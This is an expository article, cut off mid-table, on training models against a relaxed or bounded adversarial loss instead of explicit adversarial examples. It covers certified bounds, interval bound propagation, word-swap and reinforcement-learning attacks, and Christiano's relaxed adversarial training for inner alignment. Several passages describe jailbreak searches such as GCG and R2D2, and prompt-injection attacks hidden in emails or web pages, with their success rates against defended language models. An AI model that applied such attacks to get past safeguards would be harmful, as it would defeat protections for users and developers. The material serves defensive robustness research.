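# Training on an adversarial loss without constructing adversarial examples

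## What adversarial training minimises and what can replace it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on the inputs it handles worst. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, but a model with a low average loss can still have rare, severe failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where a single failure may be catastrophic. For high-stakes settings, it proposes generating examples that make the model fail and training on them.

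Adversarial training works only as far as someone can find inputs on which the model fails. This search is fairly easy with images because pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) from an image the model handles correctly to one it gets wrong. Text is made of discrete tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads, so an attacker has no such gradient to follow. An agent that acts in a game or on a road does harm through its surroundings, which do not supply gradients either. The alternative is to train on a relaxed loss, which stands in for the worst case and can be computed without producing an input on which the model fails.

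### The objective

The usual statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Take an input x with right answer y, and fix a set S of allowed changes δ. The changed inputs x + δ form the perturbation set, the versions of x on which the model should still be right. For images the common choice is every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε. If L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters, training should solve

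$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where the average 𝔼 runs over inputs and answers from the data distribution D.

The inner maximum is the adversarial loss, which is the model's highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. The outer minimum is ordinary training with the adversarial loss in place of the plain loss. An adversarial example is an input in the perturbation set on which the model fails. If the adversarial loss at x is small enough, the perturbation set around x contains no adversarial examples, because the loss is small for every allowed change. This guarantee covers only the changes in S and only inputs around x. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the average of these local maxima is only a lower bound on the worst loss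 over all the inputs a model might meet.

The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites the result that finding its exact value for a neural network is NP-hard. In practice, the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Complete verifiers, which split the question into cases until they reach an answer, settle many inputs, but difficult ones still require an impractical amount of computation, and training would need an answer for every input at every step. Practical methods therefore use an approximation, and it matters a great deal whether that approximation is above or below the true value.

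### Estimates from below and from above

An attack approaches the maximum from below. The standard one, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the perturbation set, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set, and repeats. Wherever it stops, it has found a member of the perturbation set, and the loss of one member cannot be higher than the highest loss of all. Explicit adversarial training, meaning training on the adversarial examples that such a search has found, therefore lowers a number that lies at or below the one that matters. (Kaulen and colleagues, like several other groups, give the name "adversarial loss" to the attack's value, which is a different number from the true maximum.)

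The evidence is mixed on how far the loss found by an attack falls below the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient attacks get close to the worst case, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Uesato and colleagues tested other people's defences with an attack that uses no gradients. It compares the loss at pairs of points on either side of the current image, in random directions, and estimates a slope from the differences, so it still works on models whose gradients are useless or missing. One defence's accuracy on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 fell from 75% in its original kind of evaluation to below 10%. Another's accuracy on the larger ImageNet photographs fell from 75% to 0%. The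 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only slightly from 47%. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst case and the attack's estimate "obscurity". No attack can measure this gap in full, because every attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

The attack introduces a further gap, because gradient methods cannot maximise an error count, which is flat almost everywhere, and so maximise a smooth loss instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this alone makes attacks overestimate robustness, since the input with the highest smooth loss need not be misclassified. Suppose there are three classes, and one changed image gets probabilities of 0.40 for the right class and 0.30 for each of the others, while a second gets 0.45 for the right class and 0.55 for one of the others. The first has the higher cross-entropy loss (0.92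 against 0.80), but the model still classifies it correctly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would return the first image and miss the error on the second.

Bounds approach from the other side. A classifier assigns each class a score, and the margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of its strongest rival, so a negative margin is an error. Verification methods can compute, for each rival, a value below which the right answer's lead cannot fall anywhere in the perturbation set. Feed these lowest leads into the loss, and the result is an upper bound, a number that the adversarial loss cannot exceed. The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

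loss of the input that an attack found ≤ adversarial loss ≤ loss at the lowest possible leads

If all of the lowest leads are positive, the calculation is a certificate, a proof that the model does not fail anywhere in that input's perturbation set. If any of them is negative, the input may be vulnerable, or the bound may be loose (far from the true value).

When training lowers an attack's estimate of the maximum loss, the true maximum can stay high where the attack does not search, so the model can seem more robust than it is. Lowering an upper bound below some value guarantees that the true maximum is below that value too, although a loose bound can be high even when the true maximum is low.

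The most successful recent losses for certified image classifiers combine upper and lower estimates of the maximum loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) recounts that researchers found it crucial to performance to be able to move continuously between the two. One such loss, which Kaulen and colleagues include in their comparison, is α times the upper bound plus (1 − α) times the attack's loss, for some α between 0 and 1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) replaces the attack's loss with a term that pulls the model towards the outputs of a second, already robust network, so this term is no longer a formal lower bound. Such mixtures can be above or below the true maximum, so any certificate has to come from a verifier run after training. The α-weighted loss also needs an attack at every training step, so it is only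 partly a relaxed loss.

### A case where the maximum has a formula

For linear models nobody has to approximate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the case of logistic regression, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score, and predicts +1 or −1 by the sign of that score. The loss falls as the score moves towards the right label. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the worst change moves every coordinate by the full ε against its own weight, and the score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Hence

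$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

(The formula as printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the penalty by the label as well, which is right only for label +1.)

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5), labelled +1, a score of 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a logistic loss of 0.201. If each coordinate can move by up to ε = 0.2, the score falls in the worst case to 1.5 − 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, and the loss rises to 0.341. The drop in score can be calculated from the weights and ε, without an attack. The worst input, (0.8, 0.7), can be recovered afterwards, and it does score 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. Training doesn't need it, because differentiating the formula with respect to the weights gives exactly the gradient that this input would have given.

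Kolter and Wong (2017), drawing on older work on robust optimisation, note in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that other perturbation sets change only how the weights add up. If the change as a whole is limited to a length of 0.2, the score drops by 0.2 times √5, the length of the weight vector, to about 1.05.

The damage is modest with two coordinates, but with hundreds of pixels the sum has hundreds of terms, and tiny changes to each pixel add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move by 0.25.

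Deep networks have no such formula. Their neurons switch on and off as the input changes, so the direction that increases the loss most at one point of the perturbation set may not increase it at another.

### Why more attacks can mean a shorter proof

The linear formula avoids checking inputs one at a time, and the question is how to do something similar for deep networks. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this problem in terms of optimisation, where a problem (the primal) often has a corresponding problem (the dual), any valid solution of which limits what the primal can achieve. Here the primal is the adversary's problem of finding an input on which the system behaves badly, and the dual is to prove that no such input exists. The crudest proof is a list of all inputs, each of which has been checked. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which may only go up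 or down by ε, the list would have 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. The number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which makes both the list exponentially long and the adversary's search exponentially hard.

On this view, verification makes the adversary's job easier by also allowing "attacks" that correspond to no real input. If this adversary cannot succeed, then neither can a real one, since every real input is still among the options. The benefit is a shorter proof, because a larger set can be much simpler to describe than a smaller, irregular one, and it is easier to show that a simple set contains nothing bad. Christiano's examples differ in how far they extend the adversary's options. With proofs in first-order logic, the adversary wins by describing any world that is consistent with the axioms and contains an attack. With sum-of-squares proofs,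 it may use a pseudodistribution, an object that must pass some of the tests for a probability distribution but need not be one.

Kolter and Wong's method shows the steps for a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Describing the exact set of outputs that the allowed perturbations can produce takes one yes-or-no variable for each neuron whose input could be positive or negative, so 50 such neurons mean up to 2⁵⁰ cases. Kolter and Wong instead enclose this set in a larger convex region (one without dents) and look for the smallest lead the right answer has anywhere in that region. This search is a linear program, a type of problem with a well-understood dual, and the dual here has the form of another network, much like the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. Any valid dual solution, even a poor one, gives a correct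 bound on the lead, so a few extra passes through a network can replace an exact solver. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, Kolter and Wong trained a small network with a provable error rate below 8.4% under any allowed change.

The drawback of the relaxation comes from the extra attacks it allows. Suppose a score is 1 + a − b, where the neurons a and b both copy the same input feature, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. On real inputs a and b are equal, so the score is always 1 and the logistic loss for label +1 is 0.313. If the adversary can choose a and b separately, as the simplest bounding methods in effect allow, it picks a = −1 and b = 1, which lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss to 1.313. No input can produce these values, but minimising the relaxed loss will still shrink the weights on both neurons, which impairs whatever the rest of the network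 uses them for.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect with a cruder method, a direct penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. With several classes, this penalty in effect lets the adversary choose a separate worst change for each class's score, although a real attacker can change the input in only one way at a time. Training on attacks with ε = 0.25 gave good results on MNIST, but a penalty with a coefficient a hundred times smaller, applied only to the first layer, was already too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. According to Kaulen and colleagues, networks trained on bounds still generally perform far worse on clean inputs than conventionally trained ones.

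Training can make the relaxation less harmful, however, because it changes the network. In the example above, the network could drop a and b, which cancel anyway, without changing its score. Uesato and colleagues describe the role of training in such methods as bringing the optimum of the relaxed problem close to that of the original one. Training may therefore make a network easier to verify as well as more robust. The network can stay useful only if it is possible to do the task well while also withstanding the impossible attacks, which depends on both the task and the relaxation. A tighter bound does not guarantee a better network, since the best results to date come from interval bounds, which are among the loosest.

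All of this assumes a definition of failure. For an image classifier, failure is a wrong label, but no formula separates a harmful engineering plan from a harmless one. Christiano suggested relaxing the judge together with the inputs, by extending a checker that recognises catastrophic behaviour so that it can also assess the impossible attacks. He thought the resulting proof would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the traditional sense. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a version of this in which the adversary offers a pseudo-input, which describes a class of inputs without specifying any one of them.

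### Terms for text and agents

A language model represents each word or token by an embedding, a vector of real numbers. Unlike a word, an embedding can be changed continuously, although most points between embeddings correspond to no word.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy is the rule, usually a network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, over which rewards add up. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state.

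Many of the methods for classifiers also work for reinforcement learning agents, with actions in place of classes. If a driving agent gives braking a Q-value of 5.0 and accelerating 4.2, its margin is 0.8. The agent will still brake if a bound shows that no allowed disturbance of its sensors can shift the difference by more than 0.6. This guarantee covers only one decision, and an episode may contain thousands, each of which changes what the agent sees next.

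### Four kinds of relaxed loss

Of the four kinds of replacement, only upper bounds keep the estimates in a fixed order. The others give up some of that order to use less computation or apply more widely.

Penalties and smoothing are meant to make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. One can derive a penalty by treating the loss as linear near the input. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows that if each coordinate may move by up to ε, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the input. In the linear example above, this adds about 0.11 to the loss and gives an estimated worst case of 0.31. This is below the true worst case of 0.34 because the logistic loss curves upwards from its tangent, so the penalised loss is not an upper bound even when the exact answer is known.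 Smoothing instead adds random noise to the input and uses the average result.

A search over embeddings or activations (the values that a network's neurons take while it processes an input) keeps the inner maximisation but looks for a harmful vector inside the network, where gradients are available, instead of a harmful sentence. Many of the allowed vectors do not correspond to any text, which raises the estimate of the adversarial loss, and the search may miss the worst vector, which lowers it. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

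The remaining kind replaces the worst case with the probability of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers failures so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. Suppose a failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If they are independent, the chance is 10⁻⁴⁰, and one can calculate this without seeing the features active together. A model could then be trained to reduce the estimate.

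| Kind of relaxed loss | What stands in for the worst case | Inner search | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bounds | A number that the adversarial loss cannot exceed | None over inputs; some methods adjust the bound itself to tighten it | Yes, for each input whose lowest possible margin is positive |
| Penalties and smoothing | Sensitivity to small changes, or the average result under random noise | None | None from a gradient penalty; a proven limit on how fast the output can change gives one, and a vote over many noisy copies gives one with a small chance of error |
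| Search over embeddings or activations | The worst vector found inside the network | Yes | None |
| Estimated probability of failure | A calculated chance of failure over a distribution of inputs | None in the estimate; training may add a search for the distribution on which failure is likeliest | None, since the estimate can err in either direction |

These kinds also differ in maturity. Researchers have used bounds to produce certified image classifiers since 2017. When the Alignment Research Center described its probability estimates, they had not done better than importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more samples from regions where failure seems likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

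## Why worst-case inputs are hard to find in text and in reinforcement learning

Explicit adversarial training needs new adversarial examples throughout training, because every update to the model changes which inputs it gets wrong. This is practical for an image classifier, since an attack takes a limited number of gradient steps, each of which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Images can be changed in small steps, and the gradient reduces an enormous number of possible changes to one direction. The right answer also stays the same throughout the perturbation set, so every error counts as a failure. Text and reinforcement learning each lack some of these advantages.

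| What the search needs | Images | Text | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Pixels vary smoothly | One token replaces another outright | Sensor readings vary smoothly, moves in a board game do not |
| A gradient from input to harm | Available at every point | Available for embeddings, but accurate only near the original word | Available through the policy, but usually not through the environment |
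| A way through the options | One gradient covers all pixels | Options multiply with every token | Options multiply with every time step |
| A cheap test for failure | The original label still applies | A swap can change the right answer, so a person may have to judge | A simulator can report failure, but only after running the episode |

The same rows also apply to other problems. A speech recogniser belongs with images because a sound wave varies smoothly. An assistant that reads documents and takes a long sequence of actions has the difficulties of both text and agents.

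### The number of candidates

If each word in a twelve-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are six options per position, counting the original word, and the perturbation set has 6¹² members, about 2.2 billion. A classifier that reads 1,000 sentences a second would need 25 days to check the whole set for that one training sentence. If the attacker can write freely, twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any computer to list.

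Limiting the number of swaps leaves fewer versions to check. With at most three swaps, the twelve-word sentence has 29,211 versions, which the same classifier can process in half a minute. But this search misses any failure that needs more than three swaps.

Worst-case text inputs are hard to find because the set of possible strings is very large and text can't be changed in small steps. Size alone would not make the search hard. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, far more than the number of twenty-token strings, but image attacks can still search them because one gradient gives a useful direction for all 784 pixels at once.

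Other discrete data have the same problem. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers for DNA, protein graphs and text. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters called codons, and several codons often stand for the same protein building block, so one can rewrite a gene without changing the protein it produces. The genes studied had up to 400 letters, or about 133 codons. If each codon could be written in just three ways, a gene of that length would have more than 10⁶³ equivalent spellings.

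Kuleshov and colleagues searched this space greedily. Their algorithm tries every permitted replacement of a single symbol, keeps the most damaging results and repeats. One network could tell real mouse gene segments from scrambled ones with 94.6% accuracy, and the search reduced this to 8.9% by replacing about a tenth of the letters. They attribute such failures partly to chance, because when a vocabulary is large and the dataset finite, many symbols happen to correlate with one label, and an attacker can use them to change the prediction.

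Random changes hardly reveal these failures, so a network tested only on them can seem robust. On Yelp reviews, a recurrent network was right 94.7% of the time on the original texts, 94.5% after random changes and 33.2% after the search.

### What a gradient predicts about a word swap

The loss does have a gradient with respect to a token's embedding. This gradient gives the effect of a very small movement, however, and a swap goes all the way from one word's embedding, e, to another's, e′. The usual estimate extends the slope at the original word in a straight line:

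$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)\cdot\nabla L(e)$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each word's embedding is a single number e, the current word is at 0, and the loss is 1 + 0.5e − 0.4e². The slope at 0 is 0.5, so the linear estimate of the loss is 1 + 0.5e. For a substitute word at 0.5, the estimate is 1.25 and the true loss is 1.15, which is close enough. For a substitute at 2, the estimate is 2.0 but the true loss is 0.4. An attack that picks the word with the highest estimate would choose the second substitute and reduce the loss from 1 to 0.4.

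The estimate is still useful as a filter. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it against classifiers that read text one character at a time. The paper represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of its letter. Replacing the letter a with b moves the 1 from a's place to b's, so the estimated change in the loss is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. One forward and one backward pass give these derivatives for every letter at every position. Computing the exact effect of every single-letter replacement in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 forward passes.

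HotFlip combines several changes by keeping a short list of the most promising altered texts, recomputing the gradient for each and adding another change. On a dataset of news articles in four categories, this attack caused the original classifier to make errors in 98.16% of cases. In a related test that allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, it needed to change 4.18% on average.

Even this search was too slow to run in full during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on a quicker version that computes the gradient once and applies all the most promising substitutions together. This ignores how the substitutions affect one another; the second-best one may do nothing once the best one is in place. They also left out insertions and deletions, which shift all the later characters in a word and take several times as long to generate. Training on the quick attack lowered the full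 attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error rate on unaltered articles also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes left the success rate at 95.63%, while perturbing the character embeddings, which avoids the discrete search, lowered it to 87.43%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining weakness to training against a weaker attack than the one used in testing.

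Another problem is that swapping whole words can change the correct label as well as the prediction, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. HotFlip therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech, and it did not replace very common words. Under these rules, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Looser rules would allow more attacks, but a person would have to check whether each altered review still matched its label.

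### The cost of discrete search during training

Testing each candidate input on a large language model takes a lot of computation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests, used a search called GCG, which combines gradients with trial and error. For a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG took 20 minutes to produce a single adversarial prompt on one A100, then a standard data-centre processor.

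The training method R2D2 avoids starting a new search for every example. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts, and before each model update it improves eight of them with five search steps against the current model. Every 50 updates, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts at every update would have meant 4,000 searches and taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself.

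GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, such as those that use a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary prose. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without this training.

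*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapted R2D2 to language models that classify film reviews. On Llama-3.1-8B, one training step took about 3,750 trillion arithmetic operations with R2D2's discrete search and 167 trillion when the attack altered the model's internal activations instead, a ratio of 22 to 1. On two smaller models, the ratio was between 5 and 6.

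The extra computation did not increase robustness in these tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded in 58% of cases after discrete training and in 2% after training on altered activations. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds, so the result does not show which method is better with unlimited computation.

Discrete search has worked in at least one recent case. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that an AI agent reads. The search used no gradients. A language model proposed eight rewordings of an injected instruction, a second model judged how well each one worked, and the process repeated for 30 rounds, giving 240 attempts for each training example. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s, a newer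 type of processor, or 288 processor-hours. This excludes the computation used by the attacking and judging models, which ran as a commercial service.

They estimate that the fastest gradient-guided searches take about a minute of processor time per example, so one search for each of their 19,157 training examples would need about 320 processor-hours before any training. They also tried continuous changes to embeddings, which were faster, but did not find them effective for this task.

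Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, used fixed injections for training, without searching for stronger ones. Only 1.8% of fixed test injections got through, but an attack that could make 800 attempts and learn from each one succeeded in 89.1% of cases. After the new training, that attack succeeded in 12.3% of cases. Part of this improvement came from a change to the training loss, which Chen and colleagues also tested separately, and the rest came from training on stronger attacks.

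The injections could also be reused. Chen and colleagues trained a second model, with 27 billion parameters, on the injections already found against the smaller one. This training took 56 processor-hours, and afterwards a persistent attacker using the same kind of attack still succeeded in 13.3% of cases. A developer may therefore be able to run a compute-intensive search once and use the results several times. These experiments suggest that discrete search during training is possible for models of moderate size.

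### People as the search procedure

An automatic search needs an automatic test for failure. When only a person can recognise a failure, people can also do the searching. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a language model that reads three sentences of a short story and writes a fourth. A classifier is supposed to reject any continuation that introduces an injury, and contractors tried to write continuations that did so but that the classifier would accept.

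The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote examples unaided. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's estimate of injury. The contractors judged how the replacements affected the meaning.

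| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find examples that fooled the classifier. Without the tool, the time tripled according to the abstract in the conference proceedings, but the paper's detailed figures give a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The final classifier rejected most of the examples that fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

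These times depend on who was attacking and which methods they used, and they do not bound how badly the classifier can fail. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics, they found plainer descriptions of injury that the trained classifier accepted. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, in which case other attackers could find failures as quickly as before.

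The experiment did not show that adversarial training had any effect on ordinary stories. In about 100,000 randomly chosen examples, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, even halving the failure rate would be hard to detect. Much of the classifier's reliability came from a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations.

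The method also takes a lot of labor. The training set contained 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. About 3,000 of them were injurious, and at 13 minutes each, those alone took some 650 hours. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job but failed. And however hard people work, they can't find a failure whose trigger nobody can write down, such as one that depends on a future event.

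### Two obstacles for agents

In reinforcement learning, an attacker who can alter an agent's observations can use the policy network's gradients to calculate how a small change in a camera image affects the next action. The attacker usually can't extend this calculation to later events, because most simulators, and the physical world, provide no derivative of those events with respect to the action. A crash is also a yes-or-no outcome, so there is no gradient to follow towards it. The attacker can therefore calculate which change makes a car steer left, but has to run the simulator to find out what happens after that.

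Even if every simulator supplied gradients, the worst sequence of disturbances would be hard to find, because each disturbance changes the situation in which the next takes effect. If an attacker can choose among five disturbances at every step, an episode of 50 steps allows 5⁵⁰ sequences, about 10³⁵. Choosing the most harmful disturbance at each step avoids searching them all but can miss the worst one. Suppose one disturbance makes a car brake needlessly, which lowers the reward by 2 points and has no later effect, while another makes it drift slightly, which has no immediate effect on the reward but lowers it by 10 points at the next bend. A step-by-step attack picks the braking, even though the drift does more harm overall.

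Failures can take a very long time to occur by themselves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how long agents took to fail at two simulated tasks: driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid body upright. They did not disturb the agents' observations and varied only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints. They drew these conditions from the same distribution as in ordinary operation.

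| Average episodes to find one failure (median of five agents) | Random starts | Failures from training first | Starts chosen by a learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No benefit | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The humanoid agent failed so rarely that a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the agent had trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Finding one failure through random testing took 77 hours.

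The predictor estimates from the starting conditions how likely the agent is to fail. A fully trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on failures from earlier stages of the same agent's training, when it failed often. The search draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. For the humanoid, the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

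A predictor trained on an agent's earlier failures helps only if the finished agent fails in related ways, because it has no examples of an entirely new kind of failure to learn from. It can generalise to starts similar to the ones that caused failures during training. Repeating those exact starts was less dependable. This found no failures in one of the humanoid agents, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but still had the underlying weakness.

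The same predictor can speed up an estimate of how often an agent fails, by steering importance sampling towards risky starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with this method, compared with about 510,000 with random testing, to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability. Needing fewer episodes makes explicit training on rare failures more practical. However, these results apply to natural starting conditions, and an attacker who can interfere at every step has far more options.

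### The strongest attacker is another agent

For an attacker who alters what an agent observes, the search for the best strategy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Let s be the true state of the environment and ŝ the altered version that the agent sees. The agent's policy π chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). If the policy does not change, it can count as part of the attacker's surroundings:

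$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \tilde R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a)$$

The attacker's action is the altered observation ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward R. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary decision process, whose optimal policy is the strongest possible attack. In the driving example, this attacker would learn to accept no gain now to get the 10 points at the bend.

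Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a training method, ATLA, on this result in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. ATLA alternates between training the attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed attacker. The attack is guaranteed to be optimal only if the attacker's problem is solved exactly. An attacker network trained on a limited number of episodes may fall well short of that, and the damage it causes is then only a lower bound on the possible damage.

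Alternating between training the agent and training an attacker takes many episodes because both learn from them. If each receives the same number, the total doubles. For an agent such as the humanoid, which trains on 300,000 episodes, training ten new attackers from scratch during its development, with as many episodes each, would raise the total to 3.3 million. Giving the attacker fewer episodes reduces the total, but the agent may then improve faster than the attacker and train against an outdated opponent.

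The attacker's task can also be larger than the agent's. An agent in a video game may choose among a few buttons, while its attacker chooses a value for every pixel on the screen. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) makes the attacker's task easier with an attack called PA-AD. Because the environment provides no gradient, one component learns by reinforcement which way to push the agent's choice of action. Another uses the gradient of the policy network to find the change in the observation that produces this push. PA-AD still has to learn from episodes, whereas other approaches estimate the worst attack's effect directly through a modified version of the Bellman equation, which links the value of one state to the values of the next.

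Chen and colleagues considered using learned attackers to train language models against prompt injection, but judged this almost too expensive for anyone but the largest AI companies, because the attacker would have to keep learning alongside the model. They did use learned attackers for testing, training a separate one for each model they evaluated. Given ten attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 95.1% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign.

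The board game Go is unusually well suited to explicit adversarial training because its rules are exact, games take little compute to simulate, and the winner is never in dispute. Earlier attackers had learned to beat superhuman Go programs by luring them into forming a ring of stones, which the programs then failed to defend. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from this attack, training through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy. Even many rounds of finding failures and training on them therefore left a family of related failures that attackers could still exploit.

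## Training on an upper bound of the loss

Training on an upper bound replaces the search for bad inputs with a calculation that covers the whole perturbation set at once. The procedure has six parts:

1. Fix the perturbation set.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, that hold for every input in the set.
3. From these limits, work out the lowest possible margin against each rival class.
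4. Apply the usual loss to these lowest margins instead of the actual ones.
5. Mix in some of the ordinary loss on the unchanged input, and update the weights by gradient descent on the total.
6. Start training with ε at zero and raise it gradually to its final value.

The same procedure works for word substitutions or for an agent's Q-values, as long as one can bound the inputs. Methods differ mainly in how they bound the neurons' values and how strictly they require the result to be a true upper bound.

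### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each neuron's value with its own interval and ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another. Researchers had already tried IBP, but *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced the training schedule that made it competitive.

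Take a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs h by a weight matrix W and adds constants c. If the inputs lie between l and u, it is easiest to describe them by the centre μ and the radius r of each interval:

$$\mu=\frac{u+l}{2},\qquad r=\frac{u-l}{2},\qquad \mu'=W\mu+c,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and the layer's outputs lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The absolute values appear, as in the exact formula for logistic regression, because each input may move in whichever direction does more harm. A ReLU neuron's output never falls when its input rises, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

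As an example, consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \text{margin}=h_2-2h_1$$

At x = (1, 1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so the margin is 1.0. If each coordinate may change by up to ε = 0.1, IBP gives the following intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
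| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
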